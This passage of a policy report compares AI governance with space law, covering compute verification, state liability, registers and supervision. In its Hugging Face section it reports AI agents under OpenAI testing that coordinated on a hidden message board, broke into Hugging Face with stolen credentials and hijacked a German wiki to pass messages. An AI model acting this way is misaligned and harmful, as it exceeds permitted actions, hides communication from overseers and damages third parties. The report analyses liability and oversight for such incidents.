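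Epoch AI used satellite images to follow the construction of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, and judged that three buildings were running by 18 August 2026. One sign was coloured smears on the cooling fans, which show that the blades were turning when the satellite took the picture. An image from March showed water vapour above some of the cooling towers, and one from May showed cars parked outside a building that had just opened.

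Epoch AI then used the number and type of cooling units to estimate how much power the computers use. It combined this with Huawei's disclosures and what it knew about the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips. It estimated the power at 170 megawatts and the computing capacity as equal to about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. In a separate comparison that month, it estimated that the site had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

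The images do not show the chips, so much depends on assumptions. One more building, due to open in 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 Huawei chips. Epoch AI assumes that it will be 76 percent full, like other data centres in the area, and will add the equivalent of about 37,000 H100s. If Huawei filled the building completely, it would add

37,000 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 49,000

That is almost a third more, and no photograph of the roof could show the difference.

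The estimate does put a ceiling on what the site could train. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100-equivalent, the whole site could complete a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in

3.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (81,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1 million seconds

or about 13 days, if all the chips could work together. The estimate cannot establish that the site trained anything.

Chip production puts a second upper limit on computing power, this time for a whole country. Advanced AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from how much of this memory it can get. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Such estimates are useful to a treaty because they cover chips in buildings that nobody has found, but a new Chinese memory factory could soon make them out of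 date.

### What requires access

An agreement that limited AI training runs or abilities would need checks inside the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches for rules that cover thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Because the approaches are largely independent, one could detect a violation that another missed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the devices have yet to be built or seriously tested.

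The simplest chip feature confirms location. A trusted server sends the chip a request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by December 2025, according to Reuters. The software can show whether a chip is still in the country that bought it, but not what the chip is computing.

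Inspectors could check records of a training run to learn which model a developer trained, using a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. During training, chips regularly save a short fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer later shows the inspectors its training records, and they repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on a computer they trust. If the results match the fingerprints, the records for those stretches are probably genuine.

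The inspectors would not have to repeat the whole run. If 5 percent of the stretches were false and they checked 60 at random, their chance of missing every false one would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6 percent

For a run divided into 1,000 stretches, this would take about 6 percent of the original compute. The method is still mainly a research proposal. It also covers only the chips that keep such records, so inspectors would need a reliable count of the rest.

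A model's abilities are even harder to verify. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues favour depends on audits of models, but they report that small changes in a test's wording can greatly affect the result, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think such tests can certify a model as safe. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a better prompt or tool may bring the ability out.

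The limit on perplexity that Pachocki proposed would be easier to check. Inspectors could bring text that the developer had never seen and measure the model's perplexity on it. They would still need to know that it was the developer's best model.

| What a treaty might need to know | Main tool | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images and power records | In use by private researchers |
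| How much compute a country has | Cooling, chip and memory estimates | In use, with wide margins |
| Where a particular chip is | Timed replies | Early products |
| Which model the chips trained | Repeating samples of the run | Research |
| What the model can do | Tests by outside auditors | In use, but unable to prove safety |

Based on the table, money for better tools would probably be most useful for confirming what a rival has trained. Governments have no tested way to do this, though they can already estimate a rival's compute.

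### Secrecy and hidden sites

Developers and governments may refuse inspection because it could expose model weights, training methods or military work. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States once rejected a verification plan for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' proprietary information. Secrecy around American spy satellites was likewise an obstacle to verification under the space treaty.

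Inspectors could check compliance without seeing everything. Under the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, each side inspected the other's missiles but let the host cover the warheads. AI inspectors could count chips without reading any model's weights. They could also run a test on the developer's own computers and take away only the result. Cryptographers are working on "zero-knowledge" methods, which would let a developer prove that a model meets a rule without revealing the model. Porteous suggests a similar principle for inspecting satellites. These methods reduce the secrecy problem, but both sides would have to trust the equipment that produces the results, and rival powers have not tried them with AI.

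States may also object to who does the inspecting. Sandler writes that no spacefaring nation would accept supranational supervision of its space activities. The START inspections avoided this objection because each power sent its own inspectors to the other. An early AI agreement between the United States and China could do the same. Other countries would then depend on what the two chose to tell them, as they did when France proposed its agency.

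Critics of AI treaties also worry about undeclared sites. The 100-day training run described earlier could be done with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which would need about 21 megawatts at Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity. Many ordinary data centres and factories use at least that much. Some proposals would control far smaller sites. A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would require monitoring of any group of chips equal to more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would draw about 34 kilowatts, too little for any satellite to pick out.

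The best approach is to track AI chips from the factory, since few companies can make them. START I offers a model. According to Wasil and colleagues, foreign inspectors stayed permanently at certain sites and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile or another item limited by the treaty. AI chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would have to rely more on serial numbers and sales records. A treaty would also need to account for the millions of chips that developers have already bought.

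People may reveal violations that instruments miss. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme. A secret frontier AI project would also need many engineers, any of whom might talk. This supports the whistleblower schemes that Baker and colleagues recommend, but the Iranian and Soviet programmes both ran for years before anyone exposed them. A training run can finish in months, so if inspectors take a year to find the site, the model may have been moved long before they arrive.

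## Making states answer for their companies

Treaties bind governments, but companies operate most satellites and build most frontier AI models. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty gives states "international responsibility" for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out (United Nations, 2002). It also requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities.

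The Outer Space Treaty goes further than ordinary international law, under which a state usually answers for a company only if it directed the company's conduct or failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. In *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, von der Dunk calls states "uniquely, directly, and comprehensively responsible" for private space activity. If a company breaks the treaty, its state has broken it too, even if no official knew.

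### The bargain over private satellites

The Soviet Union originally wanted to restrict space to governments, while the United States wanted to keep it open to companies such as AT&T. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) describes Article VI as the compromise that let companies operate if a state authorised them and took responsibility for what they did. The two sides had agreed on nearly the same wording in the 1963 declaration of principles.

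States then needed domestic laws to meet this duty. Norway passed a short one in 1969, the United States followed with a launch licensing law in 1984, and Britain passed its own in 1986. These laws also protect the taxpayer. American launch companies must insure against claims by outsiders, up to $500 million, and British operators must reimburse the government for claims against it. Companies now buy insurance and wait for licences because of Article VI, so it changed behaviour, which the ban on orbital bombs may not have done.

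The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state. A company might have its headquarters in one country, control its satellites from a second and launch them from a third, and each government could expect another to supervise it.

### How the Liability Convention works

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes launching states liable for damage, and the 1972 Liability Convention sets out the details. A state that only provides the launch site still counts as a launching state, so one satellite may have several. The victim's government can demand full compensation from any of them, and the launching states divide the cost among themselves afterwards. A launching state keeps this status even if it sells the satellite.

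The standard of liability depends on where the damage happens. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, so the claimant need not show that anyone was careless. The state escapes liability only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. For damage to another space object in space, the launching state is liable only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. People on the ground have not chosen to take part in spaceflight, whereas satellite operators have accepted some of its risks.

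Only states can bring claims, so an injured person or company has to persuade a government to act. The government presents the claim through diplomats, normally within a year of the damage or of learning who was liable. If a year of negotiation fails, either side can demand a Claims Commission with one member from each side and a jointly chosen chair. A state that refuses to appoint its member cannot stop the case, because the chair then decides alone. The decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must consider in good faith.

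The Convention does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals, whose remedy is domestic law.

### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canadian teams searched for the debris until October. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally. Canada's statement of claim, reprinted in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), lists costs of almost 14 million Canadian dollars but asks for only C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway, along with interest and the cost of American help.

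In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. That was

3.00 ÷ 6.04 ≈ 50 percent of the claim

3.00 ÷ 13.97 ≈ 21 percent of the total cost

Li is generous in treating the case as proof that the Convention can provide an effective remedy quickly, because the case was an easy one. The Soviet Union had reported the launch to the United Nations and admitted that the debris was its own, and one fragment had Cyrillic letters on it. Even so, Moscow took months to answer urgent questions about the reactor, and Canada waited more than three years for a settlement.

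The settlement left the main legal questions open. It does not mention the Convention or admit liability, and no tribunal ruled on Canada's arguments. Canada had argued that radioactive debris on its land was "damage to property" because it made the land unfit for use, and that the Soviet Union should pay for the search as well as the clean-up. It had also argued that the satellite's entry violated its sovereignty whether or not it caused damage, a claim that Schwartz and Berlin find extremely weak. Li writes that, as of November 2024, Canada's was still the only formal claim any state had made under the Convention.

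### Why nobody claimed for the 2009 collision

On 10 February 2009 an American commercial satellite, Iridium 33, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, about 790 kilometres up. NASA's *Consequences of the Collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251* (2009) calls it the first accidental high-speed collision between two intact satellites. Because the collision happened in space, a claimant would have had to prove fault.

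The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* summarises the dispute over the collision. Russia said its satellite could not manoeuvre and blamed Iridium for not moving out of the way. Iridium said it had no duty to avoid a collision even if it knew one was coming. Russia had no legal duty to remove a dead satellite from orbit. With conflicting information and little tracking data, neither side could prove fault. The Convention also sets no standard of care, so it was unclear what a careful operator should have done.

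Iridium's own figures show the difficulty. In 2007 an executive said the company was receiving about 400 warnings a week of objects that would pass within five kilometres of one of its satellites, and put the chance of a collision at one in 50 million per warning. On those numbers, its yearly risk was

400 × 52 ÷ 50,000,000 ≈ 0.04 percent

A company that moved a satellite for every warning would have wasted a great deal of fuel, so ignoring most warnings was arguably reasonable.

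Iridium 33's launch would also have complicated an American claim. The satellite had gone up on a Russian rocket from Kazakhstan, so Russia was arguably a launching state for both satellites. The Convention compensates for harm to people and property but not for debris in orbit, so neither government owed anything for the roughly 2,000 trackable pieces unless one hit something.

### Small fines and lenient states

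National regulators can act without waiting for damage, but their penalties have been small. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to license four tiny satellites from the start-up Swarm because it feared radars could not track them reliably. Swarm launched them anyway a month later, on an Indian rocket. It agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer oversight. One FCC commissioner, Michael O'Rielly, doubted the sum would deter others but thought the bad publicity might. Swarm later got licences for 150 more satellites, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

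In October 2023 the FCC issued its first fine over space debris, against the television company Dish. Dish had promised to retire a satellite by moving it 300 kilometres above geostationary orbit, but the satellite ran short of fuel and reached only about 122. The fine was 150,000 dollars, roughly what Dish took in every five minutes in 2022, when its revenue was about 16.7 billion dollars. A fine of this size shows operators that the regulator is watching, but it gives them little financial reason to save fuel for the end of a satellite's life.

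Stricter rules might drive operators to lenient countries, as has happened in shipping, and some governments already file spectrum claims for foreign companies with few local ties. Sea Launch shows how a state can resist this. The company, which launched rockets from a floating platform in the Pacific from 1999, was registered in the Cayman Islands. Its vessels flew the Liberian flag, and its owners were American, Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian firms. It still needed an American licence, because American law covers launches anywhere in the world by US citizens and the companies they control.

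Shared liability also helps, since it gives a careful state that provides the launch site a reason to check foreign satellites. But a company with no ties to a strict state could still find a government willing to license it for a fee. A small, poor state might accept a tiny chance of an enormous claim, particularly if it doubted it would ever have to pay.

### A model that crosses three borders

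AI makes it harder to decide which state is responsible. Suppose a company trains a model in country A and runs it in a data centre in country B. A criminal in country C then uses it to shut down a hospital in country D.

| Country | Counterpart in space law | What its government can control |
|---|---|---|
| A, where the developer is | State that launches | Testing, safeguards and release |
| B, where the model runs | State that provides the facility | The data centre and its operator |
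| C, where the user is | None | The user, through criminal law |

If an AI treaty copied the Liability Convention, D could demand full compensation from A or B. C would owe nothing, although only C's police could arrest the criminal. The Convention places liability on the states that launch an object, and an AI model, unlike a satellite, can have millions of anonymous users.

*Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by the lawyer Samuel White, suggests making states responsible for harmful cyber operations launched from their territory, whether by officials or private hackers. White accepts that proving causation and fault has been hard even in space. Cyberattacks add another difficulty, because attackers often work through hijacked computers abroad, so the country an attack seems to come from may be another victim.

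Absolute liability would suit harm that nobody asked the model to cause, because the victim can neither supervise the developer nor inspect the model. It seems too harsh for deliberate misuse, because A would pay for every crime committed with the model, however good the safeguards. A fault rule would be fairer there, but it would need the standard of care that was missing in 2009. Li recommends writing such standards for AI systems that control spacecraft.

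Once the developer publishes the weights, B may no longer be involved, since the criminal can run the model at home. A can no longer change or withdraw the model. The launching-state rule can still apply, because liability under it does not depend on control. Russia was still a launching state of Cosmos 2251 long after the satellite stopped working.

The larger problem is proof. Canada had a fragment with Cyrillic letters on it, but malicious code rarely shows which model generated it. Someone in a fourth country may have retrained the model to remove its safeguards, and A would then blame the retraining. A could also face claims for as long as anyone kept a copy of the model. China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models, would have good reason to reject such a rule.

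### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, on a difficult cybersecurity exercise. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board, and roughly 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the intruder stole internal credentials, but that Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models.

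Under a Liability Convention for AI, the United States would have been liable as the launching state for the best-known AI accident so far, since OpenAI is American. But the main victim, Hugging Face, is also an American company, and the Convention excludes a launching state's own nationals, so there would have been no international claim on its behalf. France might have had a claim if the company's French operations had suffered losses, and so might other governments whose companies had to replace stolen credentials. They would first have had to establish that such costs count as damage to property, which the Cosmos 954 settlement left open.

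In a clearer cross-border case, OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Under a liability rule like the one for space, Germany could have claimed compensation from the United States without proving fault, although the losses were probably too small to justify a diplomatic dispute.

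Absolute liability would have removed one obstacle for a claimant, the need to find a human who intended the break-in. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human had that intent. In this case, no human appears to have had it.

California took a different route on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles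 it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

These demands go well beyond the Liability Convention, which provides only for compensation. A change in testing practice would probably benefit the public more than a payment to Hugging Face. The company seemed to want something similar. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in the summer that it would not sue for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). He asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million in compute for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

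Publishing the details matters because a claimant needs evidence. OpenAI let outside investigators in, but they had only six days. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that public knowledge of the attack depends on what two companies chose to disclose, and points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. A Liability Convention for AI would need a similar investigative body. The space convention has none, which is partly why Canada had to keep asking Moscow about the reactor.

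### National supervision in late 2026

A state can meet a duty of continuing supervision only if its laws let it supervise companies. Most existing AI laws require companies to report to a regulator rather than ask for its permission.

| Jurisdiction | Main duties | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | No |
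| New York, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| United States, federal | Voluntary early access for the government; export controls | Sometimes, in practice |
| European Union | Risk assessment; incident reports "without undue delay" | No |
| China | Security assessment and registration | Yes, for many public services |

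The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for the details of the New York and California laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster is the source for those of the audit rule. New York's law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a smaller share for the largest, where the effect is closer to that of the Dish fine.

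The federal government's powers are stronger but less settled. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement, yet the Commerce Department applied its export controls to Anthropic's models that same month, and Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Such a system is hard for companies to plan around and for foreign governments to judge. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

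EU law imposes duties on any company that offers a sufficiently capable general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, which makes the rules harder to escape by moving to a lenient country. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But the office may have too few staff to use these powers well. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports just over 40 people in its safety unit, who would have to supervise every frontier developer selling in Europe.

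China comes closest to requiring prior authorisation. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require many services to pass a security assessment and register before they open to the public. But the assessment largely covers political and other unlawful content, and the rules exempt models that developers do not offer to the public in China.

Nearly all these regulatory systems are weakest before a model is released, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during that period. A launch company needs a licence before its first test flight because a test rocket can kill people just as a commercial one can. An AI law modelled on Article VI would likewise have to cover a company's internal experiments, and cep wants the European Commission to clarify how its rules treat incidents before release.

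### Certifying states instead of firms

Another weakness of Article VI is that nobody checks whether a state supervises its companies well. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organisation that would do this by certifying governments rather than inspecting individual developers. Participating states would refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries or to import goods made with those countries' AI. A country that used weak rules to attract developers could then lose its supply of chips and its foreign customers.

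Civil aviation also holds governments to account for how they oversee their companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits governments' oversight of airlines, and the United States separately assesses foreign governments against the agency's standards. In May 2021 American officials found Mexico's oversight inadequate, lowered its rating and stopped its airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the Americans restored its rating in September 2023. This is much better evidence of changed behaviour than anything the Liability Convention has produced.

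Mexico gave way because its airlines needed the American market. The same pressure might work on a small country that hosts data centres and depends on imported chips. It would work less well on the United States, which designs most of those chips, or on China, which is building its own supply. Trager's organisation could still find either country's supervision inadequate, but the other members would have to be willing to give up American or Chinese technology to enforce that judgment.

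## Building a register that states fill in

No one can hold a state responsible for a satellite without knowing whose it is. The UN Register is meant to provide that information, but it depends on what governments report.

### From a voluntary list to a treaty

The Register is older than the space treaties. In December 1961 the General Assembly adopted resolution 1721 B, which called on states to inform the UN promptly of anything they launched into orbit or beyond. The UN opened the Register the next year. The resolution was not binding and did not specify what details a state should send.

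The Registration Convention has required its parties to register their space objects since it entered into force in September 1976. *The need to improve registration practices* (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) explains that a state first enters the object in its national registry, then sends the details to the UN Secretary-General. If an object has several launching states, they must agree on one to register it. Registration also benefits that state, because the Outer Space Treaty gives it jurisdiction and control over the object. States outside the Convention can still report objects under the 1961 resolution, as Croatia did in a submission listed in UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026).

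The Convention requires five items:

1. the launching state or states
2. a designator or registration number
3. the date and place of launch
4. the basic orbital parameters, meaning the time one circuit takes, the orbit's angle to the equator, and its greatest and least heights
5. the object's general function

Parties must supply these "as soon as practicable", which in practice can mean anything from days to years, according to UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023). The Convention sets no penalty for a late, false or missing entry. UNOOSA checks that a submission came through official channels, that it does not conflict with the rule of one registering state per object, and that the technical data are in order, but it does not check the satellite itself.

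### One American entry

In September 2025 the United States sent the UN its data for launches in May and June. The first entry, reproduced in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025), describes one of SpaceX's internet satellites.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and designator | Starlink-33932, 2025-091A |
| Launch | 2 May 2025, "AFETR" (the range at Cape Canaveral, Florida) |
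| Time for one circuit | 94.26 minutes |
| Angle to the equator | 43 degrees |
| Greatest and least heights | 483 km and 482 km |
| General function | C |

The UN entered the data on 3 October, 154 days after the launch. Anyone can check the orbital figures against each other. The formula for orbital periods gives 94.26 minutes for a satellite 482.5 kilometres above the Earth, which matches the entry. Radar can confirm that the satellite is there.

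The letter C is much less informative. In American filings it stands for practical uses of space technology, such as weather or communications, but UNOOSA found that states use the same phrase for military satellites. They also use "Earth observation" and "Intended for assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence", the usual Russian wording. The Russian phrase shows that the satellite is military, but none of these descriptions would help a rival tell a weather satellite from a jammer. Some governments regard military and intelligence satellites as "deniable" and believe they need not register them, although the Convention makes no such exception.

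In its filing, the United States also states that it is "not necessarily a launching State" for every object it registers. Under the Convention, only a launching state can be the state of registry. The disclaimer does not strictly follow that rule, but it lets the United States register more satellites without conceding liability for all of them.

### How complete the Register is

UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2026) put coverage at about 85 percent in February 2026. The share has fallen since 2023.

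| Date | Registered | Launched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 15,550 | Almost 17,000 | About 92% |
| June 2024 | About 16,500 | About 18,500 | About 89% |
| July 2025 | Not given | Not given | About 88% |
| February 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 85% |

The figures for June 2024 come from Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, and the others from UNOOSA. They all cover satellites, probes, crewed spacecraft and parts of space stations, but not debris.

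The main reason for the fall seems to be that launches have grown faster than registrations. UNOOSA (2026) reported a record 2,636 registrations in 2025. In the same year companies and governments launched 4,434 satellites, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth*. The ratio is

2,636 ÷ 4,434 ≈ 59 percent

This is not the share of 2025's satellites that states registered, because many of the year's registrations were for satellites launched in 2024. The association reports that launches rose by 65 percent in 2025, so the 2024 total was about 2,690. Suppose every registration took five months, roughly as in the American filing, and launches came at an even rate within each year. Registrations in 2025 should then have covered

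(5/12 × 2,690) + (7/12 × 4,434) ≈ 3,700 satellites

A five-month delay therefore explains about 40 percent of the shortfall, and a full year's delay would explain nearly all of it. States may be at least as willing to register as they were in 2023, since even a constant delay lowers coverage when launches grow this fast.

The overall rate also depends heavily on one country. By June 2024 the United States had registered 9,621 objects, or 58 percent of the total. If it stopped filing, coverage would soon collapse, even if every other state registered all its objects.

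UNOOSA has few people to process the growing number of filings. States have traditionally sent them as diplomatic notes, which staff type into a database. UNOOSA began work on an online system in 2024. In February 2026 its director, Aarti Holla-Maini, told delegates that UNOOSA was losing four of its 25 regular posts, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Scientific and Technical Subcommittee*. Governments had saved one post that was essential to the Register, but she did not know whether she could fill it.

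UNOOSA can estimate what is missing from the register only because it has other sources. It keeps a separate Online Index that adds unregistered objects from the US Space Force's public catalogue, space agencies and the media. Our World in Data's *Annual number of objects launched into space* (2026) uses the Index for its chart and warns that the data capture only about 88 percent of objects. That figure appears to be the share that states had registered, so the chart probably misses far fewer objects than the warning implies.

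### Why objects go unregistered

For its 2023 study, UNOOSA sent a questionnaire to every permanent mission to the UN in Vienna and interviewed more than 75 officials and experts. Forty-six states and the European Space Agency took part. The answers are anonymous, which may have made officials franker but prevents anyone from comparing them with each country's record. Neither Russia nor China took part, although by June 2024 they had registered more than 4,400 objects between them.

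Some officials saw no duty to register an object because their state was not a party to the Convention, because students had built the satellite, or because it had already fallen back to Earth. Others were still waiting for data from the operator. Several had expected another state to register the object.

That last problem arises because governments use different tests for who should register. Many look for the state that controls the satellite, the one with its "hands on the joystick". One country changed its law to look for the state with authority over whoever controls the satellite. Others consider ownership, financing or which government issued the licence. The treaty text also varies between languages. Spanish-speaking officials pointed out that their version translates "procures" a launch as "promueva", or promotes, which could make a state a launching state for doing much less.

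Launches for foreign customers cause similar trouble. A state that provides only the launch site usually wants the customer's government to register the satellite, but that government may not be a party or may know nothing about the project. Some states with launch sites have registered a foreign satellite as a last resort so that it would not go unregistered. Other states and some launch companies now insist on agreeing before launch which state will register the satellite.

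Only a launching state can register a satellite, so when a satellite is sold in orbit, the buyer's government may control it but be unable to register it. The seller's government then remains the state of registry for a satellite it no longer supervises. One government learned of such a sale only after it had happened.

States also neglect to update their entries. The Convention requires parties to tell the UN when an object has left orbit, but fewer than a third of the participating parties reported that they did so or planned to. Some of the others had not yet had an object come down.

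### Proposals for AI registers

Most proposed AI registers are national. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes requiring developers to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The registration threshold would be slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would keep the weights and training data, and only the government would see the entries.

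*AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues including Hadfield, gives a more detailed proposal. Its register would also record the compute used, the type of hardware, security measures, test results and whether the weights are open. Developers would register a model before releasing it and review the entry twice a year. The threshold would exclude models released before the proposal but include the next generation.

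Both proposals include the penalties that the Registration Convention lacks. McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a percentage of their turnover. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal to use an unregistered model, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues similarly suggest that governments could refuse market access to unregistered commercial satellites.

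Hadfield and colleagues also argue that registration would expose the developers who avoid it, who may deserve closer scrutiny. This works only if the government already knows they exist. UNOOSA can list unregistered satellites because others track them, but nobody has a comparable list of training runs.

A register of models would also come too late for some purposes, since a duty to register models at release would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A register of training runs would start earlier, and the United States briefly had something close to one. President Biden's October 2023 executive order told companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with the location and size of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

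### Filing duties in late 2026

The EU has the closest existing equivalent. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will, so the notice can come before training ends. The Commission must publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, a wider gap than the Registration Convention leaves.

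China registers public AI services instead of training runs. The internet regulator publishes the names of registered services, but a model that a company or the army uses only internally can stay off the list.

California law requires developers to publish information when they release a new frontier model, but the state has no register of models. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models apparently did not reach. New York has opened registration for large developers. Officials will learn from it which companies to supervise, but not what each is training.

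### An imaginary entry for a training run

The following entry describes a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 advanced chips, the example used earlier for the cost of training.

| Field | Entry | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible state | Country A | Partly, from the company's registration and the site |
| Developer | Example AI Ltd | Partly; another company may rent the same building |
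| Location | One data centre, with coordinates | Yes, from satellite images |
| Dates | 1 March to 13 June 2027 | No; images may show that the site is running, not which job |
| Chips | 10,000 | Roughly, from power and cooling |
| Operations | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Only an upper limit |
| Model size | 400 billion weights | Only if the developer publishes them |
| Training text | 15 trillion pieces | No |
| General function | General-purpose model | No |
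| Test results | No dangerous abilities found | Only with access to the model |

A regulator could check some of these figures against each other, as with the Starlink entry. The model size and the amount of text imply the number of operations, and the number of chips then implies a run of about 104 days. But a developer could invent equally consistent figures. Radar can expose a false orbit, but a regulator would need inspectors, records from the chips or a whistleblower to expose a false report of a training run.

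An AI register would also need a much stricter deadline. Starlink-33932 was still in orbit when the UN registered it after 154 days, so the entry was useful. A 104-day training run would have ended seven weeks before such an entry appeared. One country in UNOOSA's study enters satellites in its national registry when it authorises them, then updates the entry after launch. States could similarly register a planned training run before it starts and correct the entry afterwards.

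Developers often rent data centres abroad, so governments would also need to agree in advance on who registers a run. Data centres could usefully copy cautious launch companies by refusing to start any large run until the customer shows that a government has agreed to register it.

### Commercial and military secrets

Developers have good reason to object to a public register. Knowing how much compute and training text a company used can help a rival work out how it built its model, and OpenAI withheld such details when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Detailed test results could also show criminals which model to steal. Keeping the entries confidential, as both proposals recommend, answers much of this objection at the national level. But a confidential register would still be a single database that foreign spies would want to read, so regulators should collect only what they expect to use.

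Confidentiality is harder to arrange between rival states. The United States would not give China the training details of its best models, and a promise that only UN staff would read them is unlikely to change that. States would probably leave military training runs out of the register or describe them in a phrase as vague as "assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence".

States can register military satellites partly because registration reveals little. Rivals can already track the orbit, and the owner chooses how to describe the function. The nearest equivalent for AI is the large data centre, so an international register could begin with each site's location, approximate computing capacity and responsible state, and leave the details of training runs to national regulators. Some governments already divide satellite data this way, keeping part of their national registry from the UN.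 Rivals would learn little that they could not estimate from satellite images, and they could ask the responsible government to explain any large site they found missing from the register.

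## Allocating a scarce resource by filing: spectrum and orbits

A state gains little from an entry in the UN Register, but an entry in the ITU's Master Register obliges later users of the same frequency to avoid interfering with the holder. Governments therefore file eagerly with the ITU, which receives far more claims than anyone is likely to use.

### An Australian network and its deadline

The ITU defines a satellite network as one or more satellites and the ground stations that communicate with them. Australia's AUSSAT-H-160E is a claim to several frequency bands at 160 degrees east in the geostationary orbit, where the Australian company Optus wants to put a satellite. The ITU allows seven years between a filing and first use. Australia's deadlines are in May 2027 and January 2028, depending on the band, so it must have filed in May 2020 and January 2021.

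The guide from the ITU to its radio framework describes the route from filing to Master Register:

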